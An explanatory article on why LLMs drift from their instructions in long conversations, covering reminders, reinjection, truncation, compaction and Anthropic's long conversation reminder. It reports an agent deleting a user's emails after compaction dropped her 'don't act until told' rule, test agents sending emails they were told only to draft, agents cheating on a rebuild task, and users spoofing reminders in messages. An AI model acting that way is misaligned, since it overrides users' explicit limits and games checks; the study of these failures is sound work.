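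Triggered timing had no detectable advantage over the schedule. The estimated difference was 0.11 points per rating in favour of the trigger (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). But the trigger was barely selective, because it fired after a change of just over 4 points and a typical conversation lost more than that before the second rating. With reminders, it fired at all five opportunities in the median conversation, so the researchers had in effect compared a schedule of three interventions with one of almost five. A stricter trigger might lead to fewer interventions, but it would also allow more drift before it fired.

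Specific corrections had by far the largest effect, though the design favoured them. The program built each correction from the same 18 items that the judges used to measure the outcome, so the score could rise without an equal improvement in the underlying skill. The corrections also steered the model toward its own first rating rather than the original description, so they would have helped a model that started out of character to stay that way. And they gave the model more information than a reminder does, including a comment on the current situation. Leins and colleagues call the result exploratory because they can't separate the effects of these differences.

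For the tenants' chatbot, the closest equivalent would be a program that checks each answer against the documents and writes a correction when they don't support a claim. Its value would depend on how accurate the checks are. If the program wrongly flagged a real clause in the lease, a forceful correction could lead the chatbot to withdraw a true statement.

### How long the effect lasts

The scheduled conditions also show how quickly a repetition wears off. The program intervened in every second interval between ratings, so the intervals with and without an intervention can be compared:

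| Intervention | Average change over an interval with it | Average change over an interval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | −0.55 | −4.77 |
| Reinjection | +0.82 | −5.19 |

The decline roughly paused after each prompt and then resumed. The intervals without a prompt include the steep first one, so the fading of the prompts' effect can't explain the whole difference between intervals with and without a prompt. If these conversations lost about 8 points in the first interval, as conversations without intervention did, they lost an average of 3.2 points in each of the other two intervals without a prompt when reminders were used, and 3.8 with reinjection. Conversations without intervention lost only 2.39 points per interval at that stage, so the student seems to have lost some of what it gained from each prompt.

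This is plausible, because the student replied twice in every interval and the program showed the prompt only for the first reply. When the model wrote the second, its previous reply was the only possible reminder to stay in character. Earlier replies that followed the instruction had a large effect in VerIFY, but there every earlier reply followed it. One good reply among many worse ones would be a much weaker example.

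Leins and colleagues also ran separate conversations with five scheduled prompts instead of three. At the sixth rating, when only the five-prompt conversations had just received a prompt, their average total was higher by 3.4 points for reminders and 4.6 for reinjection. At the seventh rating, when both sets of conversations had just received one, the advantage shrank to about 1.3 points for reminders and 0.3 for reinjection. The additional prompts kept the student in character for a while but had little lasting effect, so a developer who wants steady behaviour would have to keep repeating them.

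*ContextEcho* seems to contradict this. It tests an anchor, a single inserted exchange that reminds the model of its identity and shows the desired kind of answer, with a scripted acknowledgement from the assistant after each part. After long coding sessions, the anchor restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models measured, and its effect did not detectably weaken over the lengths tested.

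However, the two targets differ. Training already inclines a model to write like an assistant, while playing the ADHD student goes against its habits, so the assistant persona may be easier to restore. The anchor also contains an example to imitate, which Leins and colleagues' reminder lacked. But placebo exchanges had an effect too, and the researchers suspect that part of the benefit comes from resetting the tone of the conversation. If so, an interruption with no useful instruction might restore a formal manner, but it would be unlikely to stop the tenants' chatbot from citing outside cases.

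The simplest way to deal with fading is to repeat the instruction in every message. *DIAL* (2026) tests this in conversations of ten turns, each a request and its reply. The instruction was to work a certain concept, such as superhero stories, into the answers. Two LLM judges scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score was 1.44 in the first answer, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. Without the instruction, the tenth answer scored 0.16. When the user repeated the instruction in every message, the tenth answer scored 1.27.

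That is a large benefit, although the sharp fall at the second answer may not be caused by forgetting. The instruction came in the same message as a request, and the model could reasonably have applied it to that request alone. If so, repeating the instruction would clear up the ambiguity. A system prompt with the words "in every answer" should have less of this problem.

*DIAL* mainly tests an adapter, a small added network that adjusts the model's internal state at every token. Given the concept once, the adapter kept the score at 0.69 in the tenth answer, better than a single written instruction but well below the repeated one. After the researchers retrained it with earlier conversation in its prompts, its overall score, which also covers fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over the ten turns. The repeated instruction scored 1.34 overall in the tenth answer. A developer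 without access to the model's internals could therefore do about as well by repeating one sentence, at least in a conversation this short.

### Whether drift levels off

In Leins and colleagues' conversations without intervention, the student was still drifting at the last message. Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off, and they built a small mathematical model to explain why reminders lower that level. The basic finding is plausible, but the mathematics supports it less than it first appears to.

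They assume that *D*ₜ, the divergence from GPT-4.1, changes from one turn to the next as follows:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here *g* is the systematic part of the change, which depends on the current divergence. The term ηₜ is bounded random noise, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero when no reminder is given. If *g* is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, the conversation returns toward an equilibrium, *D*\*, where the expected change is zero.

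To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the observed changes:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

Setting the expected change to zero gives *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, *a* was 42.927 and *b* was −2.444, so the equilibrium is 42.927/2.444 ≈ 17.6. Without reminders it was 20.4. These are the estimates for all three models:

| Model | Slope *b*, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope *b*, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
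|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues say that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but the larger Llama's equilibrium rose. Judging by their size, the numbers appear to come from the rewriting task with conflicting requests, which had eight turns and reminders at turns 3 and 6.

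The researchers interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the model back toward its goal. A process with no such force gives the same result. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a constant μ plus independent noise εₜ, so that nothing carries over from one turn to the next. Then

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = εₜ₊₁ − εₜ = μ − *D*ₜ + εₜ₊₁.

This is the fitted line with *a* = μ and *b* = −1. An unusually high value tends to precede a lower one because most values are lower, just as a roll of six on a die usually precedes a smaller number. The line would explain half of the variance in the changes, an *R*² of 0.5. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B came very close to these values for independent noise, with slopes of −0.96 and −1.05 and an *R*² of 0.494 for both.

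A negative slope can appear even when divergence grows steadily. If divergence rose by 1 at every turn, with independent noise of standard deviation 4, the expected slope over the seven changes in an eight-turn conversation would be about −0.8. The formula would then give an equilibrium for a process that has none. The plotted divergence is better evidence for levelling off, because it fluctuated over the eight turns without a clear upward trend.

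The worked example has a different problem, because a conversation that followed its fitted line would move away from the equilibrium of 17.6, the point where the line predicts no change. The fitted equation multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + *b* at every turn, so the distance shrinks only if *b* is between −2 and 0. With a slope of −2.444 the multiplier is −1.444, so a conversation that starts 1 unit above the equilibrium would go to 1.4 units below it, then 2.1 above, then 3.0 below. The actual divergences stayed within bounds, so the straight line probably describes them poorly. The fit also treats all the turns alike, although reminders occurred at only two of them.

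Dongre and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a conversation can be from its equilibrium:

|*D*ₜ − *D*\*| ≤ λᵗ|*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ).

Here λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average effect of reminders. They write that the equilibrium can shift downward when δ̄ is greater than ε, but this is exactly when the last term becomes negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the upper bound after two turns is 1 − 2 = −1. A distance can't be less than zero, so the inequality can't hold.

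A reminder moves the equilibrium, and it is a mistake to treat it as bringing the conversation closer to the old one. If reminders have a constant effect δ, they lower the equilibrium level by δ/(1 − λ), and in the long run the divergence stays within ε/(1 − λ) of the new level despite the noise. With this correction, even weak reminders help a little. Dongre and colleagues present their model as an aid to interpretation, not as a proof, and their qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction.

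In the other half of the study, which is more useful to a developer, the tested models played the customers, not the assistants, in simulated shopping and airline conversations. They had to stick to a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence for all three models, by 6% to 12%. An LLM judge also rated how well the customers kept to their goal and profile on a scale from 1 to 5. The models scored 2.7 to 2.9 without the reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

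The setting may also help explain why drift levelled off there. When an airline's assistant asks which flight to change, the question reminds the simulated customer of the goal. Leins and colleagues point out that their student got no such reminders, because the friend never restated the persona. The tenants' chatbot falls between these two cases, because the tenant's questions keep bringing up the lease but would not normally repeat the rule about outside cases.

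### Reminders and unsupported beliefs

The pilot by Liu and colleagues comes closest to studying fabrication. It ran each of nine simulated personas, designed to stress the chatbot, through three twelve-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction at the start, and one with neither. Two GPT-5 models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4. The pilot also appears as *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, with the same abstract, so the two titles don't count as separate evidence.

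The average score was 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, *p* = 0.0078). With only nine pairs of conversations, this *p*-value implies that eight personas scored lower with grounding and the ninth scored the same or slightly higher.

Repetition doesn't seem to have been the reason, though. Periodic grounding scored only 0.03 points lower than the single instruction, with a confidence interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.18 points higher. Repetition may still have a small advantage, but the interval excludes anything close to the full 0.55 points. The pilot also didn't test repeating the same words, because the single instruction gave the chatbot a safety-minded persona while the other periodically grounded it.

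The judges never saw the intervention prompts, which should have kept them from favouring one condition. But a simple classifier identified the condition from the chatbot's replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so the judges may have picked up on the same differences in style. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how real users with false beliefs would respond.

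A chatbot can fabricate in ways other than endorsing a user's unsupported belief. Periodic grounding might keep it from agreeing with a tenant who insists that the courts have banned repairs clauses, but the pilot provides no evidence on whether grounding would also keep it from inventing a case in answer to a neutral question.

### Reminders for several rules

A reminder may also work less well when it has to cover many rules. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this on o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B in the formatting experiment that Kutomanov describes. The experiment used single prompts with no earlier conversation and concerned lost instructions rather than fabrication.

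The original prompts each combined a writing task with a rule, such as an essay entirely in capital letters. The models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases. When Mittal added questions, arithmetic problems or an article to summarize, compliance fell to between 67% and 88%. Another version of the prompt put the rule first, under a heading that called it important, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. With that version, compliance was 90% to 100%.

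The improvement can't be attributed to the reminder alone. Mittal acknowledges that the heading, the separate statement of the rule and the closing sentence all changed at once. The new version also dropped the essay the model originally had to write, leaving only the problem to solve. With one arithmetic problem, average output fell from 624 tokens to 317. A model has fewer chances to break a rule in a shorter answer, which may be why compliance was often higher than with the original prompt.

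Mittal also tested the effect of the closing sentence alone, combining up to five rules with up to three arithmetic problems and running each combination with and without the reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, both for o4-mini. Each combination had only ten prompts, so chance could account for much of this range. The easier combinations also left little room for improvement. Even so, the small averages are a better guide to what one general sentence can do than the rise to 90% or more.

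Formatting instructions also affected the accuracy of answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with a formatting rule and a reminder than with the question alone. On TriviaQA, which asks for simple facts, accuracy changed by less than one point. Mittal did not test the rule without the reminder in this comparison, so either one may have caused the loss. Developers who add reminders should therefore check accuracy as well as compliance.

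When there are several rules, Mittal recommends a separate reminder for each, although the study didn't test this. Repeating every rule before every answer would recreate the long list that made models unreliable. For the tenants' chatbot, a developer could repeat only the rule that matters most for the next answer. Before a legal question, that might be: "Quote the passage that supports each claim. If there is none, say that the documents don't settle the question." The rule about a formal tone could stay in the system prompt, since a chatty answer would harm a tenant much less than an invented case.

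## What happens to instructions when the context window fills

So far, the tenants' chatbot has broken a rule that was still in its prompt. As a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has to remove or shorten some of the text, which may include the rule. A developer who sees the chatbot cite an outside case should therefore check what text the model received.

| State of the rule | What the model receives | "Follow the system prompt" | Reinjection |
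|---|---|---|---|
| Present but weak | The full rule, far from the latest question | Can help | Can help |
| Cut off | Nothing, or a fragment | No use | Can help |
| Lost or altered in a summary | A different version, or nothing | No use | Can help, but the summary may contradict it |

### A token budget

Suppose the system prompt takes 500 tokens and each exchange of question and answer adds 600. After 40 exchanges, the conversation is 500 + 40 × 600 = 24,500 tokens long, and the system prompt is about 2% of it.

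In a 16,000-token window, everything fits through exchange 25, when the total is 15,500 tokens. Exchange 26 brings it to 16,100. If the software drops the oldest messages whole and doesn't protect the system prompt, the entire prompt disappears at exchange 26. If it trims token by token, the first 100 tokens of the prompt go at exchange 26 and the rest at exchange 27. In between, a rule that began "Do not cite cases from outside the documents" could lose its first two words and become an instruction to cite them.

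The same process would remove a lease that the tenant pasted into the first message. Even if the chatbot still had its rule, it would then have no documents to use and would have to decline or guess.

Protecting the system prompt takes only 500 tokens and leaves room for 25 exchanges. But the prompt stays at the top, so the developer may still want to repeat it. Over 40 exchanges, adding a 150-token reminder every four exchanges takes 1,500 tokens. Reinjecting the full prompt after every exchange, and keeping every copy, takes 20,000. In the 16,000-token window, reinjecting the full prompt this way would leave room for only about 14 exchanges.

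The added processing is larger still, because each request resends the whole history. If nothing were cut, the kept copies would add 390,000 input tokens over the 40 requests. Including one fresh copy with each request after the first, then removing it, would add 19,500.

### Truncation and larger windows

Cutting text to fit the context window is called truncation. According to OpenAI's Responses API reference, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Conversations API*, a request that is too long fails with an error by default. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the API instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation. The error is inconvenient but safer, because dropping early items can remove a rule without notice.

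OpenAI's Realtime API seems to keep the initial instructions when it truncates a conversation. A contributor to *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?* infers this from a setting for the fraction of "post-instruction" tokens to keep. This is one developer's reading of the documentation, so anyone who relies on this behavior should test it.

Current windows are much larger than the one in the example. Anthropic lists a million tokens for its Fable models, Sonnet 5 and later, Haiku 5.5, and Opus 4.6 and later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.05 million for GPT-5.4, a million for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

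The usable context window can be smaller than the advertised one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that GPT-5.4-mini, advertised with a 400,000-token window, consistently rejected inputs of about 300,000 tokens and some of about 250,000. They suspect a hidden system prompt. The API may also reserve part of the window for the reply, since OpenAI counts input and output toward the same limit.

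With a million-token window, the 500-token system prompt would not be cut off until exchange 1,666. By then it would be 0.05% of the text. A larger window therefore postpones truncation, but it does not restore the influence a rule has lost, and it lets more text accumulate after the rule. Roig's document tests showed that long inputs can also make fabrication more likely.

### Compaction step by step

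A larger window doesn't necessarily postpone compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) says that systems run compaction well before the window is full. They do so because models tend to perform worse on long inputs. The paper also describes compaction as the dominant approach for long tasks. Older software for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or an email account) often dropped the oldest messages or tool outputs instead.

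Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version for developers:

1. The API counts the input tokens and compares them with a threshold, by default 150,000.
2. If the input is over the threshold, Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The API puts the summary in a "compaction" block, and Claude continues its reply from there.
4. On later requests, the API drops every message before that block.

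At 600 tokens per exchange, this would first happen at exchange 250, even in a million-token window. The main danger, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), is that the model no longer receives whatever the summary omits, even if the application still has the full transcript.

Anthropic asks for anything helpful in its default summary prompt, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules. Developers can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely. They can also pause the API after the summary to add instructions or recent messages. With a newer option, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can choose when to compact and can keep the latest turns word for word.

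The system prompt usually survives when the context window fills. In the standard method that Salle and colleagues describe, the software starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A rule in a user message, such as the tenant's "don't send anything to my landlord until I've read it", survives only if the summary includes it.

Some products also reload other instructions after compaction. Claude Code, for example, rereads up to five recently modified files and reloads most of its startup material. But rules tied to particular folders or file types enter through the message history, so compaction summarizes them with everything else. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must last into the project's main instruction file.

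OpenAI's compaction is harder to check because its API returns an encrypted item, which a developer can't read to see whether a rule was kept. When compaction is automatic, certain settings, such as the required output format, carry over separately. For rules in ordinary language, the safest course is to send them again.

Other tools are designed to depend less on the summary. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can warn a model to save notes before compaction. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results without summarizing anything, which leaves the user's messages unchanged.

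### A lost instruction and a deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to look through an email inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue reported that the agent then lost the instruction and began deleting emails.

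Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. The explanation for the agent's behavior comes from Yue alone. Yue had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive but acknowledged that one might have remained, which could also have caused the behavior.

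Wang and colleagues tested the explanation with a similar task in 100 sessions. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions but not to act on them until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the program compacted the conversation and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 8% of the sessions where the rule survived. This makes Yue's account quite plausible, although it doesn't establish what happened in that inbox.

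When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, but restating it wasn't enough on its own. In one example, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, so a restated rule would conflict with the summary's false description of the job.

### How much survives a summary

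The inbox experiment tested one rule, while Wang and colleagues' main test, ConPACT, tested 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: ordinary chat, work with tools, and web research. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average.

They also tested whether a model followed the rule, by giving it a choice between an obedient and a disobedient answer. Random guessing would score 50%. These are the results when gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries with Anthropic's default prompt, as percentages:

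| Type of history | No rule | Rule in full history | Summary only | Summary, then the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with tools | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Web research | 49.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 94.5 |
| Ordinary chat | 51.2 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 93.6 |

This experiment is the clearest available comparison of a rule that has little effect with a rule that is lost in compaction. In the chat histories, the rule raised obedience by only 8 percentage points before compaction, and compaction removed about half of that gain. Adding the rule after the summary worked far better than in either case, probably because the rule was then at the end of a short text. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the rule's position from the benefit of the shorter text.

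The choice between two answers could have made the task artificial, so the researchers repeated it for six rules, letting the model write its own reply or use a tool. The model obeyed the rules 73% of the time with the full history, 32% with the summary and almost 100% with the rule added. In one failure, it sent an email it had been told only to draft.

The 17% figure probably exaggerates how often rules are lost in real use. Each chat history combined an average of about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first as obsolete by the last. The summaries were also tiny, typically a few hundred tokens for 100,000 tokens of history. But retention was no higher than 29% for 126 rules that appeared in real requests to coding agents.

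Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary preserved 81% of 269 user constraints. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Use only the supplied documents" is the kind of instruction that was lost more often.

A likely reason is that the model summarizes what it needs to continue the task. That includes the goal of building a search function but not the ban on using the internet, because the model can keep working without that rule, even if it ends up breaking it.

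Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In a test where agents rebuilt existing software under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary on average and never omitted all three. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three in 80% of its summaries, even though it was explicitly prompted to include constraints.

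The agents' scores on this test barely changed, because they could reread their files and carry on. A developer who measured only finished work would have missed the problem. But cheating began before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain it. An agent already breaking a rule may even be less likely to include it in the summary.

Better summary prompts help up to a point. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked for every lasting rule, the share of rules kept from the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B. With a prompt that had a section for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules from the research histories but only 7% from the chats. A prompt that works in one application may therefore fail in another.

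Storing the rules separately from the summary was more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the program attached to the end of every summary. This method kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and obedience was 93% to 96%. For the tenants' chatbot, it would preserve the request not to contact the landlord without relying on the summarizer to include it.

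### How a guess becomes a fact

A summary can also cause fabrication by keeping a claim and dropping the doubt about it. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant at turn 20 that a court may have struck down a similar clause, but that it can't find such a case in the documents. A short summary might reduce this to "courts have struck down similar clauses". When the tenant asks for a letter to the landlord at turn 30, the chatbot writes that the courts have ruled the clause void.

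This can happen without a large error at any step. The original answer was cautious, the summary shortened it, and the letter followed the summary. The chatbot may even seem to be following its rule, since the claim is now in the material supplied to it.

According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), summaries in ordinary prose tend to lose the source of each statement, and nobody can detect these errors from the summary alone. The developer has to compare it with the original conversation, which the model no longer has.

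*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which rewriting a stored memory could preserve a claim but drop the limits on its use, giving the claim more authority than its source had. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

That experiment concerned permission to act, so it doesn't measure how often a summary presents a guess as fact, but the same remedy should work for guesses. If the summary had to list the court ruling under "unverified, no source found", the chatbot would have a reason to leave it out of the letter.

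Facts can also go out of date. The same paper reports that when facts changed, memory systems that only added new entries did worse than no memory, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. If the tenant gives the rent as £900 and later corrects it to £950, the summary should contain only £950 or mark £900 as wrong.

### Storing lasting instructions separately

*Rhea*, which attributed drift to several causes, also proposed a way to rebuild the prompt before each reply. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster successor, REA. Both systems treat a lasting instruction differently from the rest of the conversation.

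A small classifier flags user messages that apply to all later replies, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words" but not "summarize this article in 200 words." The program puts the full text of each lasting instruction at the start of every later prompt.

The rest of the history goes into a second store. The program keeps the user's messages as text, and stores each model reply both as text and as eight vectors, which are compact lists of numbers that a specially trained model can read. For each new question, it computes a relevance score for every earlier exchange *i*:

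*s*ᵢ = max cos(*q*ₐ, *v*ᵢ,ᵦ).

Here *q*ₐ is one of the question's eight vectors, *v*ᵢ,ᵦ is one of the earlier reply's, and the score is the similarity of the closest pair. In REA, the model receives the full exchange if the score is above 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it receives the user's message and the compressed reply. Below 0.5, the program leaves the exchange out but can bring it back for a later question.

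Relevance scores alone would be a poor way to preserve rules. An instruction to start every answer with the letter O has nothing to do with a question about sport, so the program would leave it out. In a test of instruction following, the full system scored 8.18, compared with 5.76 for the ordinary model. Without the separate store for instructions, the system scored 1.95.

On Long-MT-Bench+, which has conversations of more than 60 turns, GPT-4 judged the overall quality of the replies out of 10. All the methods in this table used Mistral-7B, a small open model:

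| What the model received | Quality | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6.32 | 27.3 |
| Five most recent turns | 5.03 | 13.9 |
| Running summary | 1.49 | 33.6 |
| Five turns found by keyword search | 6.65 | 10.8 |
| Rhea | 7.36 | 29.1 |
| REA | 7.36 | 9.4 |

REA's main advance is speed. Its quality scores match Rhea's to two decimal places on all three benchmarks, so they aren't independent confirmation. The quality gain also depends on long conversations. With only two turns, the ordinary model scored 8.54 and both systems scored 8.49. The running summary's very poor score comes from one method with a small model, and summaries by current models should do much better.

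The weakest point is the classifier, because an instruction it misses gets no protection. Going by its published error rates, among 418 test messages it found 34 of 38 lasting instructions and wrongly flagged 21 ordinary messages. The false alarms matter less than the misses, since adding one irrelevant message to the store lowered the instruction-following score to about 7.7, while dropping all the real instructions lowered it to about 2.

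Neither version measured fabrication directly, and Hong and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters. Most developers can't train a model to read compressed replies, but they can copy the most important part by keeping lasting instructions in a separate list and including it in every prompt. A similar list from Wang and colleagues worked without changes to the main model.

### Starting a new chat with a checked summary

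A user can do something similar manually by asking for a summary, correcting it and deleting any invented cases, then pasting it into a new chat. This removes the model's failed attempts, its replies that broke the rules and most of the text that had buried them.

The new chat loses whatever the person doesn't think to include, such as the exact wording of a clause, the reason for rejecting an earlier plan, or a small correction from the middle of the conversation. It also loses the model's earlier good replies, which can help it keep following an instruction, as VerIFY showed. Restarting is therefore most useful once a conversation has gone wrong.

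Nobody appears to have tested restarting a conversation from a summary that a person has checked, but several experiments tested parts of this. The closest is Wang and colleagues' last condition, in which the model received an automatic summary followed by the rule. Obedience was 94% to 98%, compared with 59% to 71% when the model received the full history. This is good evidence for restating the rules when restarting, but it is little evidence about factual accuracy, because the test measured only whether the model obeyed.

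*Rhea* tested whether removing the model's own replies helps. On the instruction test, the score rose from 6.63 with all replies kept in full to 7.89 with none kept, and to 8.18 with only the relevant ones kept. A user who can't decide which old answers to copy would probably do better to leave most of them out and keep their own requirements.

The evidence from other tasks is less consistent. Laban and colleagues' list condition, which resembles a well-prepared restart, came close to the original performance. But summaries that nobody had checked greatly helped only one of the four models in VerIFY and didn't reduce false claims in KnowMT-Bench.

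A good restart for the tenant would contain the lease itself and the tenant's own rules, copied word for word. Each fact in the summary should come with the clause that supports it, and unanswered questions should be marked as unanswered, as in "We have not found a court ruling on repairs clauses." The tenant should compare the summary with the lease before pasting it, since the new chat will have no record of where the summary's statements came from.

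## How chatbot companies handle long conversations

A user can restart a chat that has gone wrong, but only after noticing the problem. Chatbot companies can intervene earlier because they control the system prompt, the model and the surrounding software. Anthropic adds a reminder to users' messages in long chats, while OpenAI has relied more on retraining and on separate programs that check for signs of danger. Most of the companies' published results concern people in distress. These results measure drift away from safe behaviour and are only weak evidence about fabrication.

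### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

The long conversation reminder is text that Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message in a long chat with Claude. In its 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic explained that it does this because "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." It told Claude to follow the reminder where it was relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

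The reminder is still in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists it among six reminders and warnings that Claude may receive, and its stated purpose is still to help Claude keep its instructions. Anthropic sends these texts when a classifier, a small model that scans messages, flags something "or another condition is met". Anthropic doesn't give the conversation length at which the long conversation reminder appears. According to an account on the website Codependent AI, narrated by an AI companion, both a length threshold and classifier flags trigger the reminder, which appears mainly on Anthropic's consumer chat site. Both points are plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed them.

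None of these system prompts contains the text of the reminder, so its wording is known only from copies users have posted. UX Magazine quotes a passage that users saw in Claude's displayed reasoning. A model repeating hidden text can omit or invent parts, so these copies need other evidence to support them. Much of their content matches the system prompt Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5, and one passage on wellbeing matches word for word. But anyone could have copied that passage from the published prompt, so the match doesn't prove the copies are genuine.

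| Part of the reminder, as users report it | Subject | Also in the published Haiku 4.5 prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encourage self-destructive behaviour | Wellbeing | Yes |
| Look out for symptoms of mental illness | Wellbeing | Yes |
| Don't use emojis unless the user asks | Tone | Yes |
| Don't open a reply with praise | Tone | No |
| Evaluate the user's ideas critically | Accuracy | No |

The only part here about accuracy deals with the user's claims. It might stop Claude from agreeing with a tenant who insists that the courts have banned repairs clauses, but it would not stop Claude from inventing a case. Anthropic puts rules about Claude's own accuracy in the system prompt. In a September 2026 prompt, it tells Claude to flag any name, figure or web address it can't verify, and to admit when it has no real basis for one. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the reminder repeats this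 rule.

### The dispute over the reminder

Users object that the reminder is hidden. UX Magazine compares the reminder to a restaurant manager telling a waiter over an intercom to stop being friendly to a customer who has stayed too long. Anthropic discloses the reminder's existence and purpose, but users can't read it or tell when Claude has received it.

The same gap exists for other instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a chat. Claude described detailed rules that were missing from the published prompt and attributed them to separate blocks of text for particular features. Willison concludes that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, since it could be fabricated, but this explanation is plausible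 because the feature exists and would need rules.

Another objection, made in UX Magazine, is that partway through a conversation Claude stops treating the user's ideas as valuable and starts looking for flaws and symptoms. Any successful reminder would cause some of this, because a model that has drifted into flattery has to change its manner to follow its instructions again. But if the users' copies are accurate, the rules on praise and critical evaluation would have been new to Haiku 4.5. A novelist might then get warm comments on nine chapters and a cold review of the tenth, although the writing was no worse. Anthropic could avoid this by putting both rules in the system prompt, so that they apply from the first message.

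A reminder triggered by length alone would also reach many people who don't need it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the share were the same in long Claude chats, Claude would be looking for these signs in about 1,400 users for every one who showed them. The share in long chats could be much higher.

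A classifier would narrow this down, but rare conditions are hard to detect without false alarms. Suppose a classifier flagged 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 63 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives in its detection.

Because the reminder sits inside the user's message, Claude may also mistake it for the user's own words and conclude that the user asked for a colder tone. The system prompt reduces this risk by telling Claude who adds the reminder, but a user can still type a fake one. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, warns Claude that text in a user's message may be falsely attributed to Anthropic, and that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions. This should help Claude reject the most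 dangerous fakes, though a fake that made Claude stricter could still work.

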